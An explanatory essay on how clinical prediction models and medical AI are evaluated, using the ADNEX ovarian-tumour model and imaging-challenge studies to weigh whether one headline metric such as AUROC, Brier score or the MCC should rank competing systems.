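# Whether medical AI systems should be compared by a single headline metric

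## How clinical prediction models are scored

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition or will develop it. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to treat or refer. Some models are short regression formulas that need a handful of measurements, and others are neural networks that process a heart tracing or a scan. The estimates have to be tested before patients depend on them, and there are many ways to do that. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 performance measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome.

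Which of two models scores better often depends on which of those measures is used. This raises the question of whether medicine should adopt a headline metric, meaning one measure, agreed in advance, that is used to rank competing systems whatever else their developers report. The question also applies to language models that give medical advice, but most of the vocabulary comes from risk models, and one worked example is enough to introduce it.

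One example is ADNEX, a model for women with an ovarian tumour. The International Ovarian Tumour Analysis group built it on data from 5,909 patients at 24 centres in ten countries. According to *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024), the model uses three clinical inputs (the woman's age, the level of the tumour marker CA125 in her blood, and whether the hospital is an oncology centre) and six from ultrasound, including the size of the mass and how much of it is solid tissue. It gives a probability for each of five tumour types, and the risk of malignancy is the sum of the probabilities for the four malignant types. Several medical societies recommend ADNEX, and manufacturers have begun to build it into ultrasound machines.

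A model usually looks better on the patients used to develop it than on new ones, so researchers also run external validations, which test it on people from another place or period. The transIOTA study did this for ADNEX with 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Van Calster, who belongs to the group that developed ADNEX, and colleagues reused the data in a 2024 preprint to illustrate all 32 measures. The detailed counts given here come from that preprint. The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues), appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in December 2025 and again uses ADNEX to illustrate the same 32 measures.

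### From a risk to a decision

ADNEX produces a percentage, but a surgeon has to choose between an advanced operation, suited to cancer, and a more conservative one. A decision threshold turns the percentage into a choice. It is the predicted risk at or above which the clinician or patient would act. The usual recommendation for ADNEX is 10%.

The 10% threshold expresses a judgement about harm. If ten women each have a true 10% risk of malignancy, advanced surgery for all of them will, on average, treat one malignant tumour properly and give nine women a bigger operation than they needed. A clinician who is only just willing to accept that exchange has a threshold of 10%. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5%, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per malignant tumour, to 40%, which means accepting up to three unnecessary operations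 for every two malignant tumours.

Once there is a threshold, every woman falls into one of four groups. At 10%, the transIOTA results were as follows.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 10% or higher | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Predicted risk below 10% | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

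Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the condition whom the model places above the threshold, here 414 of 434 (95.4%). Specificity is the proportion of patients without the condition whom the model places below it, here 296 of 460 (64.3%). Both calculations group patients by final diagnosis, which the surgeon does not have when choosing the operation.

Predictive values start from the model's classification, which the surgeon knows. The positive predictive value is the proportion of patients classified as high-risk who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 71.6%. The negative predictive value is the proportion of patients classified as low-risk who don't have it, 296 of 316, or 93.7%. Accuracy is the proportion of all patients classified correctly, 710 (414 + 296) of 894, or 79.4%.

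Predictive values also depend on prevalence, the proportion of patients in the group who have the condition. The positive predictive value follows from the other quantities:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The prevalence of malignancy in transIOTA was 49%. If prevalence dropped to 7.5% while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would fall from 71.6% to about 18%, because far more of the women tested would have benign tumours and could get false positive results.

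*Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)* (Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested ADNEX in UK hospitals on premenopausal women with vague symptoms and an abnormal blood test or scan. In the main analysis, 617 women had an ADNEX result, and 46 of them had ovarian cancer. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 41 of the 46, along with 142 of the 571 women without cancer, giving a sensitivity of 89.1% and a specificity of 75.1%. The specificity was higher than in transIOTA, but the positive predictive value was only 22.4%. The two studies are not perfectly comparable, since the UK analysis counted only primary invasive ovarian cancer as the condition and included women who never had an operation, but the lower prevalence of cancer in the UK study accounts for most of the difference in positive predictive value.

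In the same study, ADNEX found two more of the 46 cancers at a 3% threshold than at 10%, but it also flagged 169 more women without the disease. Sundar and colleagues chose not to name any single accuracy measure as their primary endpoint, because they wanted to evaluate such trade-offs in full.

### Discrimination

Each threshold gives its own sensitivity and specificity, so researchers often plot the results for all thresholds as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve shows sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity). In transIOTA, the 10% threshold is the point with a sensitivity of 0.954 and a false positive rate of 0.357.

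The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the most familiar measure of discrimination, which is how well a model gives higher risks to patients with the condition than to those without it. If one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour are picked at random, the AUROC is the chance that the model gave the higher risk to the woman with the malignant tumour. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours form 199,640 such pairs, and ADNEX ordered roughly 182,000 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.93).

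This is in line with the model's record elsewhere. Barreñada and colleagues reviewed 47 external validations and found a pooled AUROC of 0.93 for women who had surgery. They would expect a value between 0.85 and 0.98 at a new centre.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. But no woman would then have a predicted risk above 1%, and a surgeon using the 10% threshold would never choose advanced surgery, even for a near-certain cancer.

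### Calibration

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model gives a 20% risk to each of 100 women, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition.

The crudest check compares the total number of predicted cases with the number that occurred. The ADNEX risks of all 894 women add up to about 353 malignant tumours, an average risk of about 40%. In fact, 434 of the women (49%) had a malignant tumour, 23% more than predicted.

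Predicted and observed totals can match even when individual risks are badly off, so there are stricter checks. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread out to the right degree and below 1 when they are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval that included 1, so the spread was about right. A calibration plot shows the observed proportion of malignancies against the predicted risk across the whole range. The ADNEX curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal that marks perfect agreement, so the model underestimated risk at nearly every level. The strictest standard requires correct risks for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider practically unachievable.

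Errors in predicted probabilities matter most directly when patients are told the number. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of a model that predicts the chance that in vitro fertilisation will lead to a live birth. Even if the model is good at separating couples who will succeed from those who won't, strongly overestimating their chances gives false hope to people already under stress.

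ADNEX in transIOTA was therefore good at one thing and less good at another: it ranked the women well and gave them risks that were too low. Correcting the risks need not touch the ranking. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model with a small regression that shifted and stretched its risks to fit the outcomes without changing their order. The ratio of observed to predicted malignancies went from 1.23 to 1.00, and the AUROC stayed at 0.911. (The perfect ratio is no surprise, as they fitted the correction to the same 894 women.)

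One simulation, in which the true probabilities were known, compared a correct model with eight versions whose predicted risks had been distorted without changing the order of patients. All nine had an AUROC of 0.746, but their ratios of observed to predicted cases ranged from 0.40 to 2.30.

A model can also predict the correct total without ranking patients by risk. If it gave each of the 894 women the same predicted risk, 48.5%, the predicted total would match the observed total, but the AUROC would be 0.5 because the predictions would not separate higher-risk women from lower-risk women.

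The mismatch is not unique to ADNEX. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tests a formula from the American Framingham study on people in the Norwegian HUNT health survey. The formula discriminated about as well as newly built models, with an AUROC of roughly 0.79, but it overestimated people's risk of developing high blood pressure. A simple recalibration largely fixed this and preserved the discrimination.

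### The five domains

Van Calster and colleagues sort the 32 measures into five domains, including discrimination and calibration. For each domain, the table gives the question it covers and the value of one example measure before and after recalibrating ADNEX.

| Domain | Question | Example measure | Original ADNEX | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do patients with the condition get higher risks than patients without it? | AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
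| Calibration | Do predicted risks match observed frequencies? | Observed / predicted cases | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Overall accuracy of the probabilities | How close are the probabilities to what actually happened? | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Classification | Are patients on the correct side of the threshold? | Accuracy at 10% | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| Clinical utility | Do the classifications lead to better clinical decisions? | Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |

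Overall measures combine elements of discrimination and calibration. The Brier score, for instance, is the average squared difference between each patient's predicted probability and their outcome, coded as 1 if they have the condition and 0 if not. A woman with a benign tumour adds 0.012 to the sum before averaging if her predicted risk is 11%, and 0.98 if it is 99%. Classification measures at a 10% threshold treat both predictions the same way, as one false positive.

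Accuracy fell after recalibration, even though the probabilities had improved, because it depends only on which side of the 10% threshold each risk falls. Recalibration raised most of the risks, and the published percentages imply that 118 women moved from below 10% to above it. Thirteen had malignant tumours that the original model had missed, and 105 had benign tumours. Sensitivity rose to 98.4% and specificity dropped to 41.5%. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so the 105 new false alarms outweighed the 13 corrections.

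Clinical utility measures weight errors by how much harm they do. The best known is net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, divided by the number of patients assessed. The decision threshold sets the weight. At a threshold of 10%, finding one malignant tumour counts as much as avoiding nine unnecessary operations. The 13 extra malignancies therefore offset up to 117 false positives, slightly more than the 105 that came with them, so net benefit rose slightly while accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

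## The case for one headline metric

A hospital choosing between the original ADNEX and the recalibrated version would reach different conclusions depending on the measure. The original is more accurate at the 10% threshold, the recalibrated version has the better Brier score, and the AUROC doesn't distinguish them. Supporters of a headline metric want everyone to agree on the measure before seeing the results.

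Whether a single headline metric is a good idea depends on what it is for. Performance measures have at least four uses in medicine: ranking competing systems, deciding whether to use any of them, finding faults, and monitoring a system that doctors already use.

Ranking systems lets a hospital choose one to buy or a competition name a winner. It requires only a common scale, though the top-ranked system may still be useless.

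Deciding whether to use a system requires comparing it with simple policies that don't need one. Without ADNEX, a surgeon could offer the advanced operation to every woman with an ovarian tumour, or to none. The best of five models might lead to worse decisions than one of these policies, and ranking the five would not reveal it. Van Calster and colleagues point out that no AUROC threshold establishes that a model is useful. They argue that even good discrimination and good calibration together don't justify using a model to guide surgery.

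Developers can best diagnose a model's faults with separate measures. Low discrimination suggests that the model needs better predictors, while poor calibration can mean that a hospital's patients, or its ways of measuring them, differ from those in the development data. An overall score such as the Brier score gets worse in both cases, so developers can't use it to tell which problem they have.

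Monitoring is harder still, because doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model predicts that patients with a certain tumour will die soon even with treatment. Doctors stop treating them, the patients die soon, and the predictions look accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues call this kind of case a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They show that a model can keep good discrimination and calibration after deployment and still make patients worse off.

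The main argument for a single headline metric is that it can rank models. Van Calster and colleagues generally prefer separate reports of discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, but consider overall scores like the Brier score useful for comparing models on the same dataset. Such scores are strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score.

Supporters of a single metric argue that anyone choosing one system has to rank the candidates, and that different measures often rank them differently. If researchers can choose a measure after seeing the results, they can pick one that makes their own system look good. If each research team chooses its own measure, nobody can compare the studies. Agreeing on one measure in advance would solve these problems.

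### Choosing needs an ordering

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a handbook for teams that build machine-learning systems, recommends a single-number evaluation metric. If the metric is accuracy, for example, a classifier that gets 97% of cases right is better than one that gets 90% right. Algorithms are harder to compare on both precision and recall (other names for positive predictive value and sensitivity), because one may have higher precision and the other higher recall. Much of the appeal of a single metric is speed, since a team tries many ideas in a row and wants to know quickly whether the latest one helped.

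Google similarly advises developers to agree on a single metric, because different metrics can favour different models. It also recommends separately setting the goals a model must meet to be acceptable.

Medicine differs from a software team in ways that weaken the analogy. A team picks a metric for its own product and can replace it within days if it favours the wrong model. Ng devotes a chapter to when a team should do this. A metric adopted by a whole field would be slow to replace, because guidelines and years of published results would use it. The team can also test every candidate on the same data, which someone comparing published models usually can't do. And the team uses its metric only to decide which version to work on next, so a bad choice wastes some work but harms no patients.

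The premise itself is also open to objection, because a choice doesn't always need a score. If one system is at least as good as its rival on every measure that matters, the choice is easy, and if not, people can weigh the differences directly. For example, a clinic can decide without a formula whether the two extra cancers that ADNEX found at a 3% threshold in the UK study were worth the 169 extra false alarms.

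Defenders of a headline metric can reasonably reply that a clinic that picks 3% has in effect accepted more than 80 false alarms for each extra cancer found, and would do better to say so openly. This shows that there is an ordering behind each decision, but different decisions may have different orderings.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) choose a measure according to two features of the decision. The first is whether the doctor decides about each patient separately or has a fixed quota, such as the number of free intensive care beds. The second is whether the person choosing the model knows the decision threshold exactly or only roughly. Under their scheme, models for ovarian surgery with an agreed 10% threshold would be compared by net benefit. If the threshold is uncertain, they would be compared by the Brier score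 or log loss, which are both strictly proper overall scores. With ten free beds, models would be compared by how many of the ten patients they rank as highest-risk have the condition. On this view, each kind of decision could have its own headline metric, but medicine as a whole could not have one.

### Measures often disagree about the order

Medical imaging is a good field for seeing how much the choice of metric matters, because it holds competitions that score every team's algorithm on the same images against expert annotations and publish the rankings. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) analysed 150 competitions held up to the end of 2016, comprising 549 tasks. The organisers had used 97 different metrics in total, with about three per task, and gave no reason for their choice in 77% of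 tasks. About half of the metrics appeared in only one task.

Maier-Hein and colleagues recalculated the rankings for 56 segmentation tasks from 2015, in which algorithms outline a structure such as an organ or a tumour in an image. One common score, the Hausdorff distance, compares the algorithm's outline with an expert's. It finds the point on either outline that lies farthest from the other outline and measures that gap. A single stray point can ruin the score, so some organisers use a variant that ignores the largest 5% of distances. In one task, the algorithm that ranked last of ten under the standard version ranked first under the variant. This was the most extreme case, so it does not show how much rankings usually change.

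Similarly, recalibrating ADNEX improved every strictly proper measure but clearly worsened nearly all of those that summarize classification in a single number.

Some researchers see this disagreement as a reason to report more metrics. In *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence*, Hicks, Strümke and colleagues (2022) argue that no single metric captures all the properties people want from a model. They recalculated the results of five studies of AI in gastroenterology to show what a partial set of metrics can leave out.

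One of these studies tested software that spots polyps in colonoscopy videos. Its main result was a sensitivity of 99.7% (337 of 338 polyps). The software also gave false alarms on about 1% of video frames, and Hicks and colleagues estimated that only a third of the frames it flagged would contain a polyp. Their estimate is rough because they assumed one video of 50,000 frames for each polyp, although the 338 polyps came from 105 patients, and fewer videos would mean fewer false alarms. Still, readers could not learn about the false alarms from the sensitivity alone.

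Another study trained a neural network to find stomach cancer in endoscopy images, with the stated aim of reducing missed cancers. The network's accuracy was 87.6%. It wrongly flagged only 262 of 4,997 normal images but missed 930 of 4,653 cancer images. The study reported the resulting sensitivity of 80%, but someone ranking systems by accuracy would have no reason to look at that figure.

For segmentation, *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* also recommends against relying on one metric. A measure of the overlap between two outlines can miss a badly wrong shape, and a measure of the distance between their edges can miss a hole in the middle.

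These objections are strongest against publishing one number and nothing else. A headline metric only decides the ranking, and other measures can appear next to it. For yes-or-no classifiers, *Ten quick tips for computational analysis of medical images* recommends always reporting at least five measures, including sensitivity and specificity, but ranking methods by only one, the Matthews correlation coefficient. This is the correlation between predicted and actual classes.

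A ranking that combines several metrics can count the same one twice by mistake. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* cites an analysis of 138 imaging challenges, in three of which the organizers unknowingly used two versions of the same metric to calculate the rankings.

### What researchers report now

Many medical AI studies report only one performance measure. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Primary Health Care* (Abbasgholizadeh Rahimi, Légaré and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 90 studies that had tested or introduced AI in primary care, from a search that ended in February 2020. Thirty-one gave no performance figures for their models, 46 gave one measure, and 13 gave two or more. Each team had picked its own measure, so these single numbers were not headline metrics agreed on by the field.

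Other specialties report more metrics. In skin cancer detection, 33 of 53 studies gave several, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Skin Cancer Detection*. But the same few measures recur. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). For yes-or-no classifiers, accuracy was the most common measure at ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it. The health papers favoured AUROC. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss. The published error bars don't account for papers that the language model misread, but the gap between accuracy and these two scores is wide.

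Accuracy is also the most common metric in medical imaging. The table combines the skin cancer review with two other sources. *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence* reviews AI for brain tumour scans and had usable information on metrics for 61 studies. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined the 2023 papers of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing.

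| Studies | Share reporting accuracy | Share reporting sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer detection | 83% | 57% |
| Brain tumour MRI | 74% | 30% |
| Image classification at MICCAI 2023 | 72% | 35% |

(Some of the brain tumour studies outline tumours instead of classifying scans, so sensitivity is not always the natural measure for them.)

Accuracy is therefore the closest thing that much of the field has to a headline metric, and it reached that position by habit. It is an odd choice for medicine because it weights all errors equally. Supporters of a headline metric can argue that a deliberate choice would be better than a habitual one, while sceptics can answer that a flawed metric is hard to replace once it becomes standard.

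### Freedom to choose invites selective reporting

*Metrics for artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026) lists 207 metrics for medical AI. With so many to choose from, a researcher who wants a particular model to win can probably find one on which it does. Van Calster and colleagues warn of "performance hacking", and recommend that researchers publish their protocols in advance and share their code and data where they can.

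Clinical trials faced the same problem earlier. A trial might record deaths, strokes, hospital admissions and pain. If a drug does nothing and investigators test ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look like a real effect. Investigators therefore name a primary outcome before they start. Under CONSORT (2025), a checklist for reports of randomised trials, they should report the pre-specified primary and secondary outcomes, including exactly what they measured, how they summarised it and when, and distinguish planned extra analyses from those added later.

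The primary outcome in clinical trials is a good precedent for naming the measure in advance. It is a weaker precedent for using the same measure everywhere, because each trial has its own, and a stroke trial doesn't need to share one with an asthma trial. Primary outcomes are also often events that happen to patients, such as death or a heart attack. AUROC and the Brier score measure predictions, and better predictions may not change what happens to patients.

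Clinical trials that follow CONSORT report all harms in each group alongside the primary outcome, so readers can see when a drug that does better on that outcome is less safe. A ranking by one metric has no such check unless someone adds one, such as a minimum requirement on a second measure.

A further objection is that fixing the metric leaves other choices open. Many imaging challenges ignore missing results when they average a team's scores, and 82% of the tasks Maier-Hein and colleagues examined gave no information on how the organisers handled them. Of the 419 algorithms that did not win in the 56 segmentation tasks, 25% would have come first if their teams had submitted only their most plausible results. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have won by leaving out its poorest cases. These figures come from a recalculation, which shows that the rules allowed manipulation but not that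 any team took advantage of them.

Something similar can happen outside competitions. One of the five studies that Hicks and colleagues examined tested a network that sorts small colon polyps by type. The network could not classify 19 of 125 polyps with confidence, and the researchers left those out. The counts for the remaining 106 give 98 correct answers, or 92% (the study itself reported 94%). If the 19 had counted as errors, the accuracy would have been 78%. Neither figure is obviously the right one, since a network that hands difficult polyps back to the doctor may be quite useful, but the choice between them could easily decide a ranking. An agreement on a headline metric therefore has to specify how missing answers are counted.

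### What a fair comparison requires

Clinicians often have to choose between models that nobody has tested side by side. *Comparing risk prediction models* (Collins and Moons, 2012) notes that doctors assessing heart disease risk could pick from the Framingham score, SCORE, QRISK, the Reynolds score and others. It comments on a systematic review that found only 20 studies comparing two or more such models.

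Two values of the same metric are comparable only if the studies behind them match in several other ways. Taking each model's AUROC from a separate paper and picking the highest is therefore a mistake, even though there are few direct comparisons to use instead. If every paper reported the same metric, this mistake would become even easier to make. Comparing results across papers is the weakest step in the argument for one headline metric.

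The models should face the same patients. Van Calster and colleagues advise against direct comparisons between results from different datasets, and there is a statistical reason for this as well as a clinical one. Images that are hard for one algorithm tend to be hard for others. Christodoulou and colleagues looked at 19 algorithms from a segmentation competition, and found a median correlation of 0.67 between the scores of any two. When both algorithms face the same images, much of the luck cancels out. For two algorithms whose scores have standard deviations s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> and a correlation r, the variance of the difference on one image is

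s<sub>A</sub>² + s<sub>B</sub>² − 2 r s<sub>A</sub> s<sub>B</sub>

If two algorithms' scores have the same standard deviation s, the variance of the difference between them is 0.66s² when the scores have a correlation of 0.67, and 2s² when they are uncorrelated, as when each algorithm is tested on its own set of images. Separate test sets would therefore need to be about three times as large as a shared one to give the same precision.

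Prevalence has to match too. It strongly affects positive predictive value, as the two ADNEX studies showed, but it also affects overall scores such as the Brier score, where lower is better. A model that gives every patient a risk equal to the prevalence, p, has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% prevalence and 0.09 at 10%. ADNEX scored 0.133 in transIOTA, where the prevalence was 49%. A ranking by raw Brier scores would therefore put a model that gives everyone the same risk, tested at a clinic with 10% prevalence, above ADNEX.

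AUROC doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the mix of cases. If a hospital sends women with obvious cancers straight to surgery, the model is used only on the harder cases there, and its AUROC will probably be lower. ADNEX's AUROC varies so much between centres that ADNEX at one hospital could easily outrank ADNEX at another.

Studies also need to define the condition in the same way, which transIOTA and the UK study did not. In imaging, the reference answer is often an outline that a person drew. Maier-Hein and colleagues found four tasks in which more than one expert had annotated the images, giving 13 pairs of experts to compare. Switching from one expert to the other changed the ranking for 15% of the pairs with the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap (twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas), 46% with the Hausdorff distance and 62% with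 its trimmed variant. Ten of the 13 pairs came from a single task with five experts, so these percentages are not very reliable, but they show that a ranking can depend on which expert drew the outlines.

Finally, a comparison needs a statement of uncertainty. Half of the challenge tasks had 20 test cases or fewer. Maier-Hein and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of the test cases in each of the 56 segmentation tasks and worked out the winner each time. The original winner was stable in only 21% of tasks with the Dice coefficient, 11% with the Hausdorff distance and 9% with the trimmed variant. In one task, 67% of the losing teams could have come first if a single test case had been left out, depending on which case it was. Better design helps somewhat, as rankings were more stable when the organisers used the mean instead of the median, and when they averaged each team's scores before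 ranking instead of ranking the teams on every image and then combining the ranks.

Christodoulou and colleagues asked how often the same weakness affects published claims. They examined all 347 eligible papers from MICCAI 2023, 126 on image classification and 221 on image segmentation. More than 80% of the papers claimed a new method beat the existing ones, typically with the best result in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers backed this up with a significance test. The median lead over the runner-up was 0.01 for both accuracy and the Dice coefficient, which range from 0 to 1. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

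They then estimated, for each paper, the probability that the runner-up was at least as good as the winner, given the reported results. This can't be more than 50%, because the winner scored higher. For classification, the probability depends on how many images each method got right that the other got wrong. Suppose that two classifiers score 81% and 80% on 500 images, and that both are right on 67% of them. The winner then got 70 images right that the runner-up missed, and the runner-up got 65 right that the winner missed. That difference is weak evidence, and the formula gives the runner-up about a one in three chance of being at least as good.

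The probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25% respectively. A probability above 5% means that the evidence can't rule out chance by the usual standard, not that the claim is false. The figures cover only the 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers that gave enough information. Christodoulou and colleagues didn't have the raw data, so they had to assume how often two methods succeed on the same images, using values from other datasets. The conclusions held when they varied this assumption. The calculation leaves out some practices that would raise the probability, such as trying many models on the same test set and reporting the best.

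According to simulations, confirming a lead of 0.01 in accuracy would take a test set at least eight times the usual size, or about 4,000 images. For the Dice coefficient, it would take ten times the usual size, or about 620 images. Adopting a headline metric wouldn't make test sets larger, so competitions and journals that adopted one would also need a rule for declaring ties when the data don't show which system is better.

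## Statistical measures proposed as the standard

Several popular measures can give a model that assigns every patient the correct risk a worse score than one that doesn't, even on a very large test set. The first requirement for a headline metric is therefore that it be proper, meaning that no model can have a better expected score than one that gives the correct risks.

### Two tests for a measure

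A measure is proper if no wrong set of probabilities can score better on average than the true ones, and improper if some can. On a single small group of patients, a wrong model can still score better by chance. A proper measure is strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve the best average score, and semi-proper if some wrong probabilities can tie with them.

The Brier score shows how a measure passes. Suppose a patient's true risk is q and the model predicts p. The patient has the condition with probability q, which adds (1 − p)² to the score, and otherwise adds p². Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the expected score as p² − 2pq + q, which equals

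(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction. The first is zero only when p equals q, so the true risk is the only prediction with the lowest expected score.

At most decision thresholds, accuracy can favor a model that gets risks wrong over one that gets them right. If a woman's true risk of malignancy is 20% and the threshold is 10%, a correct model classifies her as high-risk and is right 20% of the time. A model that wrongly puts her risk at 5% classifies her as low-risk and is right 80% of the time. A model can gain accuracy in the same way by understating any true risk between 10% and 50% as below 10%. Accuracy is semi-proper at a threshold of exactly 50%, but few medical decisions have that threshold.

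A correct model can have much lower accuracy than a distorted one. In a simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, about 30% of patients had the condition and the threshold was 10%. The correct model had an accuracy of 40.8%. A version that cut every risk below 50% to a tenth of its true value and moved higher risks close to 100% had the highest accuracy, 73.7%.

The second test, according to Van Calster and colleagues, is that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or assess decisions with proper weight on each kind of error. A measure that mixes the two is hard to interpret. One example is the partial AUROC, which counts only part of the ROC curve, such as the part where sensitivity is at least 80%. The cut-off brings in a judgement about missed cases, but the decision threshold needed to reach 80% sensitivity varies with the model and the patients, so nobody can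 say how much weight the measure gives to a missed case.

Of the 32 measures in the audit, 17 pass both tests, 14 pass one, and F1 passes neither. Twelve of the 14 are clearly focused but improper, including accuracy, the Matthews correlation coefficient, sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values. The other two, the partial AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, are semi-proper but mix statistical performance with clinical value.

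Van Calster and colleagues accept sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures if researchers report them together, even though both fail the audit. A measure can pass the audit and still be a poor headline metric. The ratio of observed to predicted cases passes both tests, yet a model that predicts a 48.5% risk for every woman in transIOTA gets a perfect ratio. It also gets a perfect expected calibration error, which compares predicted and observed risks within groups of patients. The audit lists expected calibration error as strictly proper, which seems too generous, since a constant prediction is not each woman's true risk.

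### Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many patients have the condition:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

When a condition is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a rule that never flags anyone. At a prevalence of 1%, its accuracy is 99.0%. F1 and the Matthews coefficient are popular in large part because accuracy has this weakness.

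F1 combines positive predictive value and sensitivity. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX's F1 is 828/1,012, or 0.818. A rule that never flags anyone has no true positives, so its F1 is zero. But F1 ignores true negatives. If transIOTA had included another 1,000 women with benign tumours, and ADNEX had correctly classified all of them as low-risk, F1 would still be 0.818. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* adds that F1 depends on which outcome counts as positive. If ADNEX's task were to find benign tumours, the same 894 classifications would give an F1 of 0.763.

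Leaving out true negatives makes sense for some tasks, such as marking lesions on a scan, where the places that software correctly left unmarked can't be counted. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about such cases. But when a model is used to choose an ovarian operation, each true negative is a woman it would spare unnecessary surgery.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four numbers:

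MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the classifications are no better than chance. ADNEX scored 0.625. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes it as the standard for yes-or-no classification in every scientific field. The paper's main argument is that a high MCC always comes with high sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and negative predictive value. A high AUROC guarantees much less and contains no information about the predictive values.

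A standard machine-learning method trained on three sets of patient records illustrates how the AUROC can look respectable when other measures are poor. For patients with hepatitis C, the AUROC was 0.78, but the positive predictive value was close to zero and the MCC was only 0.135. For patients with kidney disease, the AUROC was 0.875, but the MCC was only 0.128, mainly because specificity was low.

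Chicco and Jurman are right that an AUROC on its own can hide a very poor predictive value. Their remedy is the MCC, which they calculate at the conventional threshold of 50% and recommend when both classes are equally important. Medicine rarely meets these conditions. For ovarian surgery, clinicians' thresholds ran from 5% to 40%, and none of the clinicians regarded a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. Chicco and Jurman also compare the AUROC, which covers all thresholds, with the MCC at a single threshold. A low MCC at 50% may mean that the model is poor, or only that 50% is the wrong threshold.

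Chicco and Jurman themselves show that the MCC also shrinks towards zero as a condition becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. By their formula, ADNEX's value would fall from 0.62 at the 49% prevalence of transIOTA to about 0.32 at 7.5%. This rules out comparisons between hospitals but doesn't matter when every model is tested on the same patients. The main problem then is that the measure is improper. In the simulation, the correct model had an MCC of 0.190, while the best score, 0.338, went to a version that predicted fewer than half of the cases that occurred. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) also constructs a case in which extra errors raise the MCC from 0 to 0.07.

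Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, replied to the proposal with an experiment on records of 6,214 people arrested in Florida, some of whom reoffended. By removing some records and duplicating others, Li made 156 versions of the data, all the same size, in which the proportion of reoffenders ranged from 8% to 83%. Li then used 18 metrics to score predictions from five machine-learning models and a random guesser. Across the versions, AUROC varied least, both in the values it gave each model and in how it ranked them.

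The design favours AUROC somewhat, since the other metrics used a fixed 50% threshold, at which the models flagged almost nobody when reoffending was rare. Li found that considering all thresholds made evaluations more stable in general. Stability is useful for comparing results across places, but it doesn't show that the top-ranked model is the right one. A measure can also be stable because it leaves out something that varies, and AUROC leaves out calibration.

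### AUROC and the divided risks

AUROC measures how often a model gives a higher risk to a patient with the disease than to one without it, counting ties as half, so it does not depend on the size of the risks. Dividing every ADNEX risk in transIOTA by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.911, but the predicted risks would add up to only about 3.5 malignant tumours, when 434 occurred. At the 10% threshold, sensitivity would drop from 95.4% to zero, and no woman would get advanced surgery.

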